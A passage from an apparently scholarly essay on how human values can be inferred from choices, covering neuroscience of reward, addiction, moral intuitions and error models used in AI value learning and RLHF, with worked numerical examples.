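Sotala cites the way feelings spread as evidence that they carry learned value. Someone afraid of snakes may refuse to visit a zoo, then grow anxious about conversations that might lead to an invitation there. A reinforcement learner passes value back from one state to the states before it in the same way. The example fits his theory of how the brain stores value, but it fits less easily with a theory of what people care about. The fear of conversations is a learned concept with a strong feeling attached, yet most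 people who had it would call it a problem.

Shard theory divides values up further. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, a research centre that studies how to make AI benefit people, describes Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's version. In this version, when a friend smiles at a woman's joke, the woman's brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. Over time these thoughts form a "friendship-shard", an influence on her decisions that becomes active when the friend is around. Her values are the collection of such shards. *Reward is not the optimization target* adds that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and that an agent shaped by reward need not want reward.

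Shard theory easily explains why workers order different snacks at different times of day, since hunger activates different shards. On this theory, as in the view of Infante and colleagues, no single set of preferences lies behind the changes. Pope and Turner also use the interaction of shards to explain many human biases, but this makes biases harder to tell from values, because a friendship-shard and a biscuit-shard form in the same way. To call one a value and the other a bad habit, we have to add something to the theory, such as the person's opinion of each.

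### Whether the brain computes a common value

All of this may assume that the brain is more orderly than it is. Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), argue that the brain may not normally compute a value for each option on a common scale. Many researchers think the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, computes these values.

Researchers have found neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex whose activity rises with the value of an option. But in an early and influential experiment, a neuron responded weakly to option B when the monkey's alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. If the neuron had been measuring B's worth, its response would have stayed the same. The activity of most neurons in the region shows no relation to value, and the rest may be responding to which juice is on offer or how much attention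 it attracts. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, which they believe nobody has run: two offers of 0.05 ml of juice should together produce the same response as one offer of 0.10 ml.

Some researchers think people often learn what to do without learning what anything is worth. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner that adjusts its tendencies to act may end up always taking the third action, with tendencies of strength 0, 0, 1 and 0. No other action would yield more juice, but anyone who read those strengths as values would wrongly conclude that the fourth action was worthless.

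There is also behavioural evidence from a study in which people learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and separately which of two others brought punishments less often. When they later had to choose between the worse option from the rewarding pair and the better option from the punishing pair, they tended to pick the one from the punishing pair. This strongly suggests that they had learned which option to choose in each pair rather than how good each option was.

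Hayden and Niv's deepest objection is that we may be unable to recognise a value signal if we find one. To show that some neurons carry value and not just preference, an experimenter would need cases where the two differ, but experimenters measure value by preference. Hayden and Niv call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem", and it is the same difficulty that arose with the mug sellers.

Hayden and Niv's article is an opinion piece, and they grant that the brain can calculate values when it needs to. De Font-Reaulx reads much of the same literature as converging evidence for simple value representations. Even if Hayden and Niv are right, people could still have values. A description at Marr's computational level need not match any one part of the machine. For example, a chess program may play to control the centre without storing that aim anywhere. But if Hayden and Niv are right,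 neuroscientists can't find someone's values by locating the right neurons and measuring their activity.

### Wanting without liking

Research on reward offers one useful distinction. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that wanting something and liking it depend on partly separate processes in the brain. He and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' brains. The rats would starve surrounded by food, but when the researchers put sugar on their tongues, they licked their lips as normal rats do. Mice with unusually high dopamine worked harder for sugar but didn't seem to enjoy it more.

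Juechems and Summerfield describe how liking and wanting normally work together. An animal may like sugar because it has tasted good before, while hunger makes the animal want it more. In Berridge and Terry Robinson's theory of addiction, drugs sensitise the wanting system, so a person can crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less.

If Nora wants biscuits intensely but barely enjoys them, a record of her biscuit-eating would not reveal this fact about her brain. Sotala thinks it is evidence against counting the craving among her values, because what truly matters to us seems to involve liking, while wanting without liking looks more like a compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture, and it has clear exceptions. A mountaineer may be cold and frightened for most of a climb and still care about it more than about anything she enjoys. So we can't infer what someone values from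 what she likes alone, but a gap between wanting and liking is a reason to ask her about it.

### Addiction as a mistake

Bernheim and Rangel built a model on this research in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), five years before the more cautious method that leaves the mug at $5 unranked. They argued that addicts' drug use is often a mistake, that experience with a drug makes people sensitive to cues that trigger its use, and that addicts know they are susceptible and try to manage it.

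In the model, a person begins each period in a "cold" state, in which she chooses what she prefers, including how to spend her time. Depending on that choice and on her history of drug use, she may meet a cue that puts her into a "hot" state, in which she takes the drug whatever she prefers. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that an evening without the drug is worth 10 to her and one with it is worth 4. A party adds 2 but carries a 50 percent risk of a trigger, while at home the risk is 10 percent. The two plans are then worth

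party: 2 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9

home: 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4.

Suppose a woman stays home from parties she would enjoy in order to avoid a drug, but sometimes takes it anyway. An observer who assumed that she always chooses what she prefers would have to explain why she gives up the parties.

A taste for self-control could explain that too. Bernheim and Rangel prefer their explanation because of how drugs act on the brain. They argue that the brain normally learns to forecast how much pleasure an activity will bring, but addictive drugs act directly on the forecasting mechanism and make it predict far more pleasure than they deliver. This is an error in the same sense as the gambler's belief about coins, since we can compare the forecast with the pleasure that follows.

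Experiments can count against claims of this kind. In 2004 David Redish proposed that cocaine adds a surge to δ that no amount of expectation can cancel, so the drug's learned value keeps rising. If so, an animal should keep learning from cocaine even when it already expects the drug. Panlilio and colleagues (2007) tested this by adding a second signal to one that rats already associated with cocaine. Contrary to the prediction, the rats learned little about the new signal. This result is evidence against one account of how the forecast goes wrong, but no experiment on rats could show that an accurate forecast of pleasure is what a drug user cares about.

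### A drug and a tumour

In some medical cases, the evidence for a fault seems overwhelming. People with Parkinson's disease take dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine, to help with movement. Weintraub and colleagues (2010) examined 3,090 patients for compulsive gambling, buying, sexual behaviour and binge eating. They found at least one of these in 17.1 percent of patients taking an agonist and 6.9 percent of those who were not. About 5 percent of all the patients had a gambling problem.

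These patients did not receive their drugs at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Even if the drugs caused all of it, they would account for 10.2 of the 17.1 percentage points, or about six in ten cases among those taking an agonist. Judging by these figures alone, there is a good chance that a given gambler on the drug would have gambled anyway.

We can learn more from his own history. Dodd and colleagues (2005) described eleven patients who became pathological gamblers while taking agonists. Seven started gambling this way within three months of starting the drug or raising the dose. In the other four, the gambling took longer to appear but stopped after they came off the drug.

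Burns and Swerdlow (2003) reported the most famous case, a 40-year-old teacher with no known history of sexual interest in children. He began collecting child pornography and made advances to his young stepdaughter, and a court convicted him. Before his sentencing, he went to hospital with a headache, and doctors found a large tumour pressing on his right orbitofrontal cortex. After surgeons removed it, the behaviour stopped and he eventually went home. When he later began collecting pornography again, a scan showed that the tumour had grown back, and surgeons operated again.

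The tumour almost certainly caused the change. The behaviour appeared with the tumour, disappeared with it and returned when it regrew. Even in one patient, that pattern is better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison. The tumour, its regrowth and the way an agonist acts on dopamine receptors are facts about tissue, while the sudden onset and the reversal are facts about behaviour. The timing of these changes in behaviour links them to the tissue.

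None of this makes the behaviour a fault. Schrag and Trimble (2001) described a man who started writing poetry soon after he began dopamine treatment for Parkinson's disease. Poetry that appears with a drug is as much a product of that drug as gambling is, and it might also stop when the drug is stopped, but few people would call it a symptom to cure if the patient was glad of it. The gamblers and the poet differ in what they think of their new behaviour and in how it affects their lives.

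The teacher knew his behaviour was wrong and tried to hide it, though he said his desire for pleasure had overridden his restraint. His disapproval is evidence about his values that didn't come from the scan. He had had a strong interest in pornography since adolescence, and Burns and Swerdlow thought the tumour had probably worsened an existing tendency by weakening his control. If so, part of what the tumour released was already his. We side with his restraint over his desire partly because he did, but we would do the same if the tumour had also destroyed his objections. We would then be relying on his earlier values, or on our own view of how adults should treat children.

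In these cases, the brain evidence shows that one cause explains a cluster of changes, and that removing the cause brings back the person's earlier behaviour. If he prefers his earlier self both before and after treatment, there is very little left to dispute. Similar evidence is not available for the mug sellers, because they have no tumour to remove and no earlier self to go back to.

### Whether economists need brain data

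Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) that evidence of this kind has no bearing on economics. Economic models describe people as choosing *as if* they maximised some quantity. They don't describe how the brain does it, so no discovery about the brain could refute them. Hayden and Niv recall Milton Friedman's comparison with an expert billiards player, who makes shots as if he knew geometry. Gul and Pesendorfer also held that when economists say someone is better off with an option, they mean that she would choose it, and on that definition a brain scan can't show that she chose against her own welfare.

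Bernheim and Rangel gave the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking left, though they know the traffic comes from the right. Nobody thinks these visitors enjoy the risk. Gul and Pesendorfer replied that an economist can call this a mistake without mentioning the brain, by treating "look right first" as something the visitors could not reliably do at that moment. Their other choices show that they want to avoid being hit by a car.

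Colin Camerer replied in *The Case for Mindful Economics* (2008) that economists had relied on choices alone because they once had no way to observe anything else, and that they should not turn this into a principle now that they can. He compared the brain to a firm. Economists used to treat a firm as a box that turned inputs into products, and they learned a good deal when they began to study the contracts and incentives inside it. Two theories that fit existing choices equally well may describe different processes, and so make different predictions about how people will respond to a new drug, tax or advertisement.

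Camerer has the better case on prediction. If craving depends on cues, removing cigarette advertisements should help smokers who want to quit, and it would be strange to refuse brain evidence about whether craving does depend on cues. On welfare, Gul and Pesendorfer are right that brain data alone don't show which choices serve a person's interests. But their own definition of "better off" is also a normative assumption, and the gamblers on dopamine agonists are a good reason to doubt it.

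### Discounting moral intuitions

The same dispute arose in ethics. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people would pull the switch but not push the man. When Joshua Greene and colleagues (2001) scanned people considering such dilemmas, those that involved harming someone up close produced more activity in brain regions associated with emotion, while less personal ones produced more activity in regions associated with working memory.

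Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer thought this helped to discredit the intuition against pushing. Singer argued in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) that our ancestors lived in small groups where people could harm each other only at close range, and that we inherited a strong emotional reaction to such violence. They had no switches that could kill at a distance, so we have no such reaction to flipping one. He thought it made no moral difference whether a method of killing was ancient or new.

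Selim Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009). He thought the best version of the argument ran roughly as follows:

1. The intuition against pushing responds to whether the harm is up close and personal.
2. Whether a harm is up close and personal doesn't matter morally.
3. So the intuition gives us no good reason to think that pushing is worse.

A scan could at most support the first step. The second is a moral claim, which people have to judge by thinking about cases. Someone who accepts it can discount the intuition without knowing which part of the brain produced it. Berker also objected that evolution shaped our concern for saving lives as well as our horror of pushing, so Singer's evolutionary explanation would count against both. He also questioned some of Greene's evidence. Greene had reported that people who approved of up-close harm took longer to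 answer, as if overcoming an emotion. McGuire and colleagues (2009) reanalysed the data and found that this result depended on a few dilemmas in which almost everyone quickly rejected the harm.

Berker is right that the argument depends on its second step. Greene has since stressed that we can use science to learn what our intuitions respond to, which we often don't know. In a later experiment, 31 percent of people approved of pushing the man by hand, while 63 percent approved of using a distant switch to drop him through a trapdoor. Readers who thought they objected to using a man's body to stop a trolley may be troubled to learn how much people's approval depends on touching him. But this evidence came from a questionnaire, and it can persuade only readers who already think that touch shouldn't matter so much.

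Evidence from brain injuries doesn't settle the question either. Koenigs and colleagues (2007) found that six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which overlaps the site of the teacher's tumour, were more willing than other people to endorse harms like pushing the man. Someone who agrees with Singer could say the damage had freed the patients from a bias, but most people would say they had lost something that matters. Nearly everyone takes the second view of the teacher's case, because we already agree that what he did was wrong.

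Berker described one way in which neuroscience could help. If a brain region became active whenever people made plain errors in mathematics or logic, and also whenever they had a certain moral intuition, that would be a reason to re-examine the intuition. It would not prove that the intuition was an error, since the region might do something useful that goes wrong when applied to mathematics.

There is no such match for the mugs. Brian Knutson and colleagues (2008) scanned people as they bought and sold consumer goods, and found a larger gap between selling and buying prices in those whose right insula was more active when they sold products they liked. The insula is active in many tasks, including ones where people expect pain or loss. The simplest interpretation is that these people found it unpleasant to part with the goods. Someone who thinks the sellers made an error will say this feeling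 inflated their prices, and someone who disagrees will say it was the sellers' reason for asking more.

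## How a learner is given a model of human error

A machine that learns what people want needs an *error model* of how their choices depart from their values before it can turn a list of those choices into a reward function. Someone has to supply that model in advance, so the engineers who build the machine can't wait for agreement on what the mug sellers' unpleasant feeling means.

The learner starts with many candidate reward functions, each a guess at how much the options are worth to the person. For each candidate R, it uses the error model to work out how probable her actual choices would be if R were correct. It then shifts weight towards the candidates that made her choices probable, following Bayes' rule:

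P(R | choices) ∝ P(choices | R) · P(R).

P(R) is the probability the learner assigned to a candidate R before seeing any choices. The error model supplies P(choices | R), so every conclusion about the person's values depends on that model.

### The noisy-choice model

Most learners use the *noisy-choice model*, also known as Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability that a person picks an option proportional to exp(β × u), where u is the option's utility to her and β measures how reliably she picks what is better for her. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best. With two options, A and B,

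P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u_A − u_B))),

so she slips most often when the options are nearly equal in value.

Suppose a woman has crisps and fruit in her kitchen and takes the crisps on 8 evenings out of 10. With β = 1 and three candidates that start with equal weight, the update looks like this:

| Candidate | Utility of crisps minus fruit | Chance of crisps each evening | Probability of her ten choices | Weight afterwards |
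|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers crisps | 1.39 | 0.8 | 0.0067 | 87% |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.5 | 0.00098 | 13% |
| Prefers fruit | −1.39 | 0.2 | 0.0000016 | 0.02% |

If the learner can consider any difference in utility, the best fit gives crisps odds of 8 to 2. That requires exp(u_crisps − u_fruit) = 4, so the utility of crisps is higher than that of fruit by ln 4, or about 1.39.

Now suppose the engineer believes that crisps within reach tempt the woman regardless of what she cares about, and sets this temptation at 2 units. The odds of her choosing crisps become exp(u_crisps − u_fruit + 2). For these odds to equal 4, the difference in utility has to be ln 4 − 2, or about −0.61, which means she values fruit more. Both models give crisps a probability of 0.8 every evening, so they fit the ten evenings equally well, and would still do so after a thousand more like them. The data determine only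 the sum of the utility difference and the temptation, so which snack a helpful machine should buy depends on the temptation the engineer assumes. This is a small case of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

The engineer could also ask the woman to choose each morning for the evening ahead. If temptation affects only immediate choices, the second model predicts she will order crisps about 35 percent of the time. But even if she did, someone could still say she wants different things in the morning and in the evening, as people said of the workers and their Mars bars.

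Unlike the temptation term, changing β can't reverse the ranking of the two options. At β = 2 the gap shrinks to 0.69, but the crisps stay ahead, because for any positive β a noisy chooser picks the better option more than half the time. A learner that models human error only as noise will therefore infer that a person prefers whatever she usually chooses.

### Training on human comparisons

Companies use the same noisy-choice formula to train language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), annotators see two answers to a prompt and mark the better one. Engineers then fit a *reward model*, a program that gives each answer a number, so that the formula predicts the annotators' marks. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues,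 2026) notes that engineers typically use one fixed β for all annotators and all comparisons.

If three in four annotators favour the longer of two equally good answers, a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula will score the longer one higher by ln 3, and the language model will learn to write needlessly long answers. The formula treats the majority's choices as preference and the minority's as noise, so nobody has to decide what counts as a bias.

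*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises such models for relying on rational choice theory and suggests starting from resource rationality instead. A learner built that way could expect the shopper to buy the bigger jar by mistake on the day the smaller one is cheaper, rather than conclude that she likes big jars.

### False beliefs and temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) made an early attempt at a richer error model in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They were concerned about people like the man who smokes every day and wishes he could stop. A learner might predict his behaviour very well but misread what he values. Their learner considers two systematic sources of error, false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*.

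Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward that arrives after a delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1 per day, $100 now counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow as 55, so the person takes the $100. When the same two sums are 30 and 31 days away, they count as about 3.23 and 3.44, so she plans to wait for the $110, but on the thirtieth day she changes her mind and takes the $100.

Evans and colleagues distinguished *naive* people, who don't foresee that their preferences will reverse, from *sophisticated* people, who do. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Beth has similar preferences but foresees that she would go into the shop, so she takes a longer route that avoids it.

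The learner concludes from Alice's walk that she either acts very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, because she set out for it, but not much more, because she gave in. The learner weighs her values, beliefs, foresight, discount rate and randomness together. So if Beth's route passes a closed noodle shop, the learner also considers that Beth may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

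In another example, a person ends up with doughnuts on two walks and at the café on one. The learner assigns a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. A learner whose model leaves out hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers doughnuts and has to treat the café visit as noise.

To check these inferences, Evans and colleagues showed the walks to people. Of the 50 who saw all three, 27 (54 percent) thought the walker preferred the café, a result that guessing could easily produce. Another experiment gave better evidence. In it, 120 people first saw the walker go straight to the café on two occasions. They then rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of a walk like Alice's, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of one like Beth's. Without that background, people more often mentioned false beliefs or a liking for one particular doughnut shop.

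Evans and colleagues chose which errors the learner could consider. They judged its success against ordinary people's judgement, and named finding a better standard as a priority for later work. Their model counts undiscounted utility as what a person really prefers. In the disputed case of Joe and the cake, it therefore treats Joe's preference at the mirror, rather than his preference in the cafeteria, as his real one.

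### Learning the error from data

Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing the biases by hand in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They simulated agents that moved around a grid with various built-in biases, and trained a neural network to reproduce the way the agents planned. Because they had programmed the biases themselves, they knew which behaviour was an error. To separate the planning from the rewards, the network needed either some tasks whose rewards it already knew or an assumption that the agents were close to rational. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the losses from the network's imprecise planning outweighed the gains from learning the bias. Horter and colleagues report that this line of work often finds it helpful to build in known biases.

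In *Human Irrationality: Both Bad and Good for Reward Inference* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan simulated irrational agents by altering the equation that a rational agent would use to evaluate its actions. They found that a learner with the correct model of an agent's irrationality could infer more about that agent's rewards than about those of a perfectly rational agent.

A learner that sees a rational walker reach the café can infer only that she prefers it to doughnuts. It can infer from Alice's lapse that she prefers the café by a small margin, provided it knows that she is naive and how steeply she discounts. A wrong model of her errors can do real harm.

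Hard decisions can be informative in a similar way. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses how to learn the way people weigh one kind of mistake against another by watching them repeatedly choose between two actions under uncertainty. If a doctor's tests were always conclusive, she would treat exactly the patients who were ill, and her choices would not show how she weighs a missed illness against a needless treatment. But if she treats a patient who has a 30 percent chance of being ill, she must think a missed illness is more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as a needless treatment. The paper proves that greater uncertainty makes such preferences easier to identify, and that uncertain problems can reveal them exactly even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

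### What annotators believe about the machine

Evans and colleagues modelled false beliefs about the world. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, studied what annotators believe about the machine they are helping to train. Suppose an annotator compares two clips of a self-driving car, one on a short road along a cliff and one on a long road inland. She may prefer the cliff road if she expects the trained car to drive perfectly, but she will prefer the inland road if she expects it to be clumsy. In both cases she wants a quick and safe arrival.

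The usual formula adds up the rewards within each clip. An alternative scores each action by how far it falls short of the best possible driving. Dandekar and colleagues replaced the perfect driver with the one the annotator imagines. Leaving out the discount on later steps, the probability that she prefers a clip is proportional to

exp(α Σ A_belief(s, a)),

where α plays the part of β, and the sum runs over each action a and situation s in the clip. A_belief is how much better it is to take the action and then let the imagined driver carry on than to let that driver take over at once.

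The ideal belief is defined as the one that leads annotators to give the comparisons that produce the best trained policy. If an annotator misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained policy provably falls short of the best achievable one by at most δ/(1 − γ), where a reward's value is multiplied by γ for each step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.9, a misjudgement of 1 lowers the trained policy's value by at most 10. The proof covers simple settings in which annotators apply their beliefs without noise.

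In simulations on a grid with a cliff, the share of an agent's steps that were random varied, and simulated annotators made assumptions about that share. When the agent never moved randomly, annotators who knew this produced an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 for those who assumed it moved randomly half the time. When it did move randomly half the time, accurate annotators produced −7.36, and those who assumed it never did produced −8.45. But when 10 percent of steps were random, annotators who assumed none were did better than accurate ones, 3.11 to 1.47.

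Dandekar and colleagues then ran a study with people. Some participants watched a video of a simulated car driving well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. All then compared pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. After exclusions, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but neither group differed clearly from the control group. The analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence, so the effect on ordinary answers is less certain.

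A standard learner would conclude that people in the crash group care more about caution, when they may only have expected worse driving. Whether an answer was mistaken depends on how well the trained car performs under the true reward function. The researchers wrote that function for the grid, but nobody had one for the car. They suggest showing annotators typical clips of the machine's current behaviour, to correct their beliefs instead of changing the learner's formula. They warn that showing selected clips instead would amount to manipulation.

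### Inferring values from other values

A learner that already knows some of a person's values can use them to spot an error. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies off a shelf. If the learner knows that Ben hates anchovies, it has reason to think he meant to take the tuna.

De Font-Reaulx's main concern is values that people never get to show. He has never had to run from a scorpion in his bedroom, but he values not having one there. He argues that a learner could predict this from his concern for his health. He writes the value of an outcome o as

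V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is its value for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes, by the person's own estimate, to the expected value of a further outcome x. Suppose that Miriam, who got a flu shot, rates having flu at −10 and not having it at 0. She thinks the shot cuts her risk from 30 to 10 percent. Being vaccinated then has a value to her of −1 − (−3) = 2, even if she cares nothing for vaccination itself.

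The formula uses Miriam's own probabilities, so being vaccinated would have a value of 2 to her even if the vaccine were useless, as long as she believed it worked. A learner could therefore use De Font-Reaulx's proposal, which he argues for but does not test in an experiment, to model how a false belief shapes a person's values. He asks what a machine should do for someone who values smoking only because they think it is harmless, but leaves open whether it should correct for that belief.

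### Giving less weight to suspect answers

Horter and colleagues, whose paper appeared in May 2026, do correct for suspected errors, by changing β from one comparison to the next. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability, D, that a cognitive bias influenced the annotator's answer. The learner then uses

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β drops to one half, and k controls how sharply it drops. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, an answer with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, while one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02 and has almost no influence on the reward model.

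In the crisps example, using the same β every evening gives crisps the higher fitted reward. But if the β for the two fruit evenings is more than four times the β for the eight crisps evenings, fruit gets the higher reward. A judge that classes crisps as a temptation can therefore reverse the learner's conclusion even though the woman's choices are the same.

Horter and colleagues used two collections of questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring, the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. Each question had an answer labelled as correct and one that showed the bias. They simulated the annotators instead of recruiting people, and had the biased answer win three comparisons out of four. They then trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, on these comparisons. On the larger collection, with about 29,000 test cases, the model gave the correct answer 42.4 percent of the time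 before this training, less than 2 percent of the time after training with any fixed β, and 67.6 percent of the time after training with the varying β.

Every fixed β failed, as the noisy-choice formula predicts, because a three-to-one majority puts the biased answer ahead at any positive β. How well the varying β works depends heavily on the judge. For the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85 percent of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with training at a fixed β. For the four types where the judge did little better than chance, accuracy rose by one point at most. The improvement seems to have come mostly from the judge's opinion of the answers, with the annotators' comparisons contributing rather little.

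The people who compiled the questions decided which answers were biased, and the judge's task was to match their decisions. Horter and colleagues also used a few labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it had the direction backwards. Relying on the compilers' decisions is reasonable for the gambler's fallacy, which we can check against the odds. But Horter and colleagues also mention people's greater sensitivity to losses than to gains in their account of how annotators go wrong. If a judge treated that as a bias, it would discount the mug sellers' answers, and the learner would adopt the choosers' valuation without anyone having argued for it.

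They acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret answers only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. The Allais paradox and mug experiments are also long-running, and researchers still disagree about whether the people in them made mistakes.

### Intervening to expose a bias

A system could test the person instead of asking a judge. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues proved in October 2026 when this can work. In their setup, a user repeatedly chooses among several options, each with a fixed but unknown probability of success. She updates her beliefs after each result and picks options in proportion to how likely she thinks each is to be the best. The observer sees her choices but not their results.

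Suppose first that her perception is faulty in a constant way. She recognises a success 75 percent of the time and mistakes a failure for a success 15 percent of the time. An option that succeeds 60 percent of the time then appears to her to succeed with probability

0.75 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.51.

She will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option really succeeds 51 percent of the time. The same holds for every option, so the observer can't tell from her choices whether she is biased, however many are recorded. In simulations, several statistical classifiers were right about half the time, as was Qwen3-4B, a small language model.

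In the version of *confirmation bias* that Biechy and colleagues study, the user always recognises a success, but she is more likely to mistake an option's failures for successes the more she already trusts it. She may then stay with an inferior option forever. In one simulation, the total loss of biased users after 1,000 rounds was 17 times that of unbiased users.

The observer can expose this bias by making the user's favourite option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user soon stops choosing it, while a strongly biased one sees successes and continues. An observer that could also force the user to keep choosing the option classified 95 percent of simulated users correctly after about 16 rounds. An observer that could only make the option fail when the user chose it freely needed about 27 rounds, but unbiased users experienced fewer failures on average, 9.6 instead of 16.1.

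The method doesn't work for every bias. If a user sometimes misses successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, forced failures don't reveal her bias, because she perceives them just as an otherwise identical, unbiased user would. Nobody has yet shown whether an observer could detect confirmation bias from choices alone.

Interventions would add nothing to Christiano's complete table of a person's behaviour, but they help here because Biechy and colleagues consider only two kinds of user and specify how each learns. A customer who stays loyal to her usual café through a bad month would look biased to their observer. Biechy and colleagues accept that habits, changing goals or attitudes to risk might explain real people's choices, and that their guarantees hold only within the model.

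The model also defines a user as biased if she misperceives a result, which is objectively either a success or a failure. This definition suits a question like whether a medicine worked, but it suits Nora's biscuits less well because there is no objective success to compare with her experience of eating one.

Biechy and colleagues ran no tests on people. They say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users, and that systems should never fabricate outcomes.

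### What language models assume about people

A language model can also serve as an error model that nobody has to write down, because it has learned assumptions about how people choose. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, compared these assumptions with a large record of people's choices between gambles. They gave five models 9,831 problems and asked what a person would choose.

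When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of which gamble people would choose had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the one with the higher average payoff. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule, and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, GPT-4o gave less rational answers, which were closer to what people did.

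Liu and colleagues also asked the models to infer what people liked from what they chose, using 47 observations from an earlier psychological study. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's, seemingly because people also assume others are rational when interpreting their choices. So a language model can agree closely with human judges about someone's preferences while sharing their mistake about how that person chooses. This is a problem for anyone who follows Evans and colleagues in using human judges as the standard.

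Average payoff is a disputable standard of rationality. Someone who takes a certain $5 over a 60 percent chance of $10 gives up a dollar on average, but she may dislike risk. Her caution counts as irrational by this standard, although expected utility theory allows it.

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024. More recent tests mostly examine what language models choose for themselves. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering default to maximising expected gains. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), prospect theory fits GPT-5.1's choices almost perfectly (a correlation of 1.00) but people's choices less well (0.67). If newer models still expect others to choose as they do, the problem that Liu and colleagues found remains, but these results don't test that directly.

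*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) compares language models' answers with people's answers to survey questions about spending. Most of the models failed to match the spread of human answers, but GLM Flash and Argon matched both the spread and the typical answer well. This suggests that the mismatch isn't inevitable, though a model can predict how answers vary without identifying which are mistakes.

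Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, looked for the process behind the choices. They asked 12 models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro, to choose between a standard and a premium version of products such as jam. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat and others as a routine errand. Like people, every model chose the premium version more often when it was a treat, on average more than twice as often.

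Sun and colleagues used as their benchmark a theory of human choice in which a treat makes people care more about quality and less about price. They could measure this in ten of the models, though not in GPT 5.4 or Gemini. Only 26 percent of the combinations of model and prompt showed both shifts. The theory could be wrong about people, but if it is right, a language model can respond to context much as a shopper does and still be a poor guide to whether the treat changed what she wanted or only what she noticed.

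## What happens when the built-in error model is wrong

A learner with a wrong error model can mistake a value for a fault and discard it, or mistake a fault for a value and act on it. Suppose Nora and Martin each let a machine order their food. Nora craves sugar and wants to be rid of the craving, while Martin is glad he has no such craving.

Nora's machine uses the noisy-choice model. It records that she eats biscuits most evenings, infers that she likes them and orders more. With more biscuits in the cupboard she eats more, which the machine counts as further evidence that she likes them. Then one morning she asks it to stop buying them. Because its error model allows only for noise, the machine treats her request as one odd choice against hundreds of evenings and attributes it to chance. If the model also allowed for temptation, the request would be strong evidence of it, because someone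 who simply liked biscuits would have little reason to ask.

Martin's machine has an error model that treats a lack of interest in sweet food as a symptom of low mood, so it ignores his refusals and adds a pudding to every order. Martin complains, but the machine had predicted that he would. Suppose he would complain with probability 0.95 if he values plain food and 0.90 if his refusals are a symptom. If the machine assigned a 90 percent probability to the symptom before his complaint, it still assigns 89.5 percent afterwards.

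Later evidence can correct a learner only if its model gave the truth some probability at the start and the truth predicts something that the mistaken account doesn't. A letter in which Martin explained why he joined his order would probably be more useful evidence than a complaint. The machine's actions also affect what evidence it gets. If it stopped ordering plain food altogether, Martin could no longer choose it, and the machine would lose its best evidence that it was wrong. This is why a discarded value is often harder to recover from than a mistake like the one about Nora, who can still object to the biscuits.

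### Mistakes about actions, information and plans

A learner can also go wrong when the person has reasoned without error. In an essay from the same value learning series as Armstrong's, Steinhardt and Evans describe how a learner may misunderstand which actions a person can take, what she knows, and what she is planning. If no setting of the model matches how she really chooses, the model is *misspecified*, and it may predict her behaviour well but get her values wrong.

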